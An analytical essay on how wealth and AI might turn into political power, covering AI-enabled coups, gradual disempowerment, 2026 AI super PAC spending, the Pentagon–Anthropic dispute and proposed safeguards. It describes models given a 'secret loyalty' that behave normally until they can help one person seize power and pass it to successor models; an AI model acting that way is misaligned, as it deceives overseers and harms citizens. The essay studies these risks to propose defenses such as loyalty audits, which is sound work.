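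Some political spending doesn't appear in campaign records. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues found that corporate foundations gave more to charities in a representative's district after that representative joined a committee important to the company. They estimate that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount 2.5 times what companies' political action committees give to campaigns. For a company that faces limits on campaign contributions, charity can be the nearest unblocked strategy for gaining influence.

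Money seems to buy a hearing fairly easily, but votes or laws much less reliably. It has been harder to turn into political power than into goods on a market, but that was when political work required people.

### When a ruler no longer needs helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to collect taxes. Money can pay them, but they can still refuse. In August 1991, members of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

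*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems. If the leader controlled how those systems behaved, no one would be left who could block an illegal order by refusing it. The leader wouldn't need to replace a whole army, because small forces have carried out successful coups when other units didn't intervene.

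Suppose a president wants to ignore an election result and needs 20 commanders and officials to cooperate. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of cooperating, the chance that all 20 do is about 12 percent. If AI systems that always obey replace 18 of them, the chance that the other two both cooperate is 81 percent.

Real people don't decide independently, since one general's refusal can encourage others. Copies of an AI model are even less independent because they all have the same training. If the president gives the 18 jobs to copies of a model that reliably refuses illegal orders, all 18 will refuse, and the coup will be harder than with people. Whether automation makes a coup easier or harder therefore depends on how developers train the model and who can change it.

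Davidson and colleagues describe two further dangers. A developer's chief executive or a rogue employee could give a model a *secret loyalty*, so that it behaves normally until it has a chance to help one person take power. If that model helps to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and eventually to systems used by the army. The second danger is exclusive access. If AI systems take over AI research, one developer might pull far ahead of everyone else. A few people inside it could then use its compute to run thousands of copies of its best model, which could plan strategy, find weaknesses in computer systems or design weapons in place of expert staff that a small group could never have recruited in secret.

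Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without anyone planning a coup. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to treat people reasonably well. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more jobs, competition pushes companies and governments to use it. They then depend less on people, who lose bargaining power even if they keep their legal rights. Those who profit can spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people with AI. Voters could object, but the government would have less reason to respond because it would no longer need their work or taxes.

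States that live off oil revenue are a rough comparison, since they too depend less on taxing their citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that relying on oil exports made them less democratic. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Oil states still usually needed human soldiers, so they can't show what happens when a government doesn't need people at all.

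Anthropic, whose models the US military uses, accepts the argument about helpers. The constitution it published in January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models, says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to help them. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic makes the request. Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly. But the constitution covers general-access models, and Anthropic has separate models for national security users. If only the general-access models are trained to refuse, this safeguard would be missing from the models a coup would most need.

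AI may also make persuasion cheaper. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign video. If this worked outside an experiment, money spent on compute could win votes more effectively than money spent on advertising. But a campaign would have to get people to talk to its chatbot, and its opponents could run one too.

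### What still limits conversion

An AI company's wealth depends on a government that enforces contracts and protects property. A government can also freeze the company's accounts or send police to its data centers, which are hard to hide and can't move. Until an AI company can resist physical force, its compute is more like a valuable factory than an army.

If several developers have similar models, a customer or a government can switch between them, so no developer can demand much in return for access. Developers also need compute, which requires chips, electricity, cooling and land. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and even a developer whose software could do any office job would have to wait for power lines to be built. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume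 uninterrupted progress in AI. While shortages last, they could give people time to respond.

These limits constrain a company much more than they do a head of state, who already commands the police and can change some of the rules. The danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* is often that someone with legal authority uses AI to escape the conditions attached to that authority. Wealth may play only a small part in such a case.

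### AI money in the 2026 elections

The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested how much political influence the AI industry could buy. Most of its election spending went through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

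The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard for AI. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

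The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's main AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost even though Public First spent roughly twice as much as Leading the Future, which is hard to explain if money decided the race. Leading the Future got the result it wanted but gained little in policy, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

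Some of the networks' results look much better than this. CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, and that every candidate backed by Public First except Bores had won. But a group can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how much this matters for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network and a model for the AI groups:

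| Races in which Fairshake spent | Won | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 |

About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. The crypto industry took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. Brown won election to the Senate again in 2026, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

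The AI networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Their caution fits the field experiments, which found that campaigns have more effect in primaries, but Sledge's sources attributed it to public anger about data centers and jobs. The industry's largest spending on a close race was $4.8 million from groups that favored AI development, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent. The industry's support may have been a liability, like the nuclear weapons in Baldwin's example of a race for mayor.

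On the same day, according to Stan, voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. They used political power to deny wealthy companies land for compute, which is the reverse of turning wealth into political power.

None of this measures the effect of the spending very well. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost whoever supported them. White also suggests that much of a super PAC's influence comes from legislators' fear of it, and election results don't show when a legislator drops a bill to avoid a fight. Losing close races should reduce that fear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

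The elections mostly tested whether AI makes people rich enough to buy power by the old methods. The super PACs paid for campaigns that still had to win over human voters. The results are good evidence that wealth does not easily turn into political power in an election, but they offer little evidence about what would happen if compute replaced the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers need.

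Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The donation may still have freed the nonprofit's other funds for elections.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government tested the second argument more directly, because it concerned whether an AI supplier could refuse. Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

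In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept.

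If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The government could then use its legal authority to get AI services without the supplier's consent. Lin points out that the two threats conflict, because together they treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

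Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the law in the Washington case as rarely used and contrasts using it with ending the relationship through ordinary procurement.

The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. In April, an appeals panel in Washington refused to pause the designation made under one law. MeriTalk reports that the panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a conflict. In August, Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she struck down the designation made under the other law. But on September 25, the Washington appeals court upheld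 the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company has asked the full court to reconsider, and Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably agree.

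The case is evidence against the fear that AI companies can easily turn wealth into control over a state. Anthropic, a leading developer, couldn't keep two conditions in a contract, while the government had legal authority and could turn to rival suppliers. If Anthropic's estimate is right, one decision by the executive branch cost it many times what all the AI super PACs spent on the elections. A loss that large makes it harder to explain why companies spend so little on politics, unless money is a poor way to prevent such decisions.

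But the case supports the worry about leaders who no longer need helpers. Anthropic was like an officer who refuses an order, and the government could punish it and turn to someone else. The refusal was also weaker than it sounds. Lin found that the restrictions were purely contractual, and that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model.

The appeals court's majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The concern is reasonable, because an army needs equipment that keeps working in battle. But a model that would refuse to help with a coup must also be able to stop mid-operation. A government that buys only models that never refuse gets more reliable weapons but removes the check that Anthropic's constitution is meant to preserve.

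### Whether defenders can use the same strategies

People can also use money, compute and influence to stop someone else from taking power. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) made a general version of this point about AI systems with goals that people don't share. The assumption is that whatever such a system could do to gain influence over the future, people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. They wouldn't need to know their final goals yet, because the influence would be flexible enough to use later. If the assumption holds, people who start with 99 percent of the world's resources could expect to keep about 99 percent of the influence.

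In politics, the assumption would mean that most people can protect themselves by copying whoever is trying to take over. If a billionaire's agents search every regulation for loopholes, citizens' groups can use agents to do the same and report what they find. If one candidate uses persuasive chatbots, the others can too. The fight over Bores was partly like this, since each network spent money to counter the other's spending.

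Christiano mainly wanted to find where the assumption fails, and several of his exceptions apply to politics. People may be unable to build AI systems that are both trustworthy and as capable as an attacker's. People are also physically fragile, so an attacker who doesn't care about them can make threats that they can't safely copy. An attacker can also manipulate the people who are supposed to make decisions.

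Another exception is that people want to use some of their resources to live well, not just to accumulate more. Suppose an attacker starts with 10 units of compute and everyone else has 90. If both sides reinvest everything and grow by 20 percent a year, the attacker's share stays at 10 percent. But if everyone else uses part of their compute for medicine and entertainment and grows by only 10 percent, the attacker catches up after about 25 years. They could match the attacker's growth, but only by giving up much of what they wanted the compute for.

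The assumption also treats the defenders as one group. In a real political conflict, they have to find each other and agree on a plan, and each may hope that someone else will pay for it. AI could help them coordinate, but a small group with exclusive access to the best models would have a head start. Some resources also can't be redirected quickly. A million citizens with laptops may own more processors than one data center but can't easily combine them to run a large model.

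Fungibility therefore helps defenders most when they have similar access to AI and enough time to respond, and least against a sudden seizure of power. A coup can succeed in a few days, long before a majority can convert its money into anything that would stop the coup. Defenders need to have protections in place beforehand.

### Safeguards by the conversion they block

Proposals to prevent wealth or AI from dominating politics differ in which exchange they would stop:

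| Safeguard | Conversion it would block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on campaign spending | Money into elected office | Donors can use lobbying, charities or outside groups |
| Sharing access to the strongest models | Compute into an exclusive advantage | Wider access can help criminals too |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Control of training into control of whoever uses the model | Auditors may miss a well-hidden loyalty |
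| Government AI that obeys the law and not one leader | Public office into unchecked force | A leader may be able to change the law or the model |
| Models that refuse to help seize power | Compute into the labor a coup requires | Buyers can choose another model |
| Several competing suppliers | A developer's position into a veto over the state | One supplier's refusal matters less |
| Taxes on AI income that pay for benefits to citizens | AI profits into a hold over people who have lost their wages | The government may depend on a few companies for revenue |

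Spending limits have the best evidence behind them. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) studied a Brazilian reform that capped spending in mayoral elections, with a formula that gave some towns stricter caps than similar towns. Stricter caps attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made incumbents less likely to win reelection. But caps don't stop someone from taking power without winning an election, and US courts have struck down most limits on independent spending.

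Among the other measures, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models not to assist with coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and give several groups, not just a few insiders, access to powerful capabilities. They also recommend that governments buy AI from more than one company and require military systems to follow the law. These measures have hardly any track record, so the main argument for them is that each blocks a step in a plausible plan for taking power.

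Having several suppliers stops one developer from dictating terms to an elected government, but it also lets the government replace a supplier that refuses, as the Pentagon could. A refusal by one company's model is therefore a weak safeguard unless its competitors' models would refuse the same order.

Legislation could make all AI vendors refuse. The Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" of Claude, so if Congress banned mass surveillance of Americans with AI, that use would fall outside the contract. The ban would also apply to every other vendor, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by switching suppliers. Elected representatives would be making the decision, which answers Hegseth's objection to a company with a veto. Courts and officials would still have to enforce the ban, so it would work best while the government still needed their cooperation.
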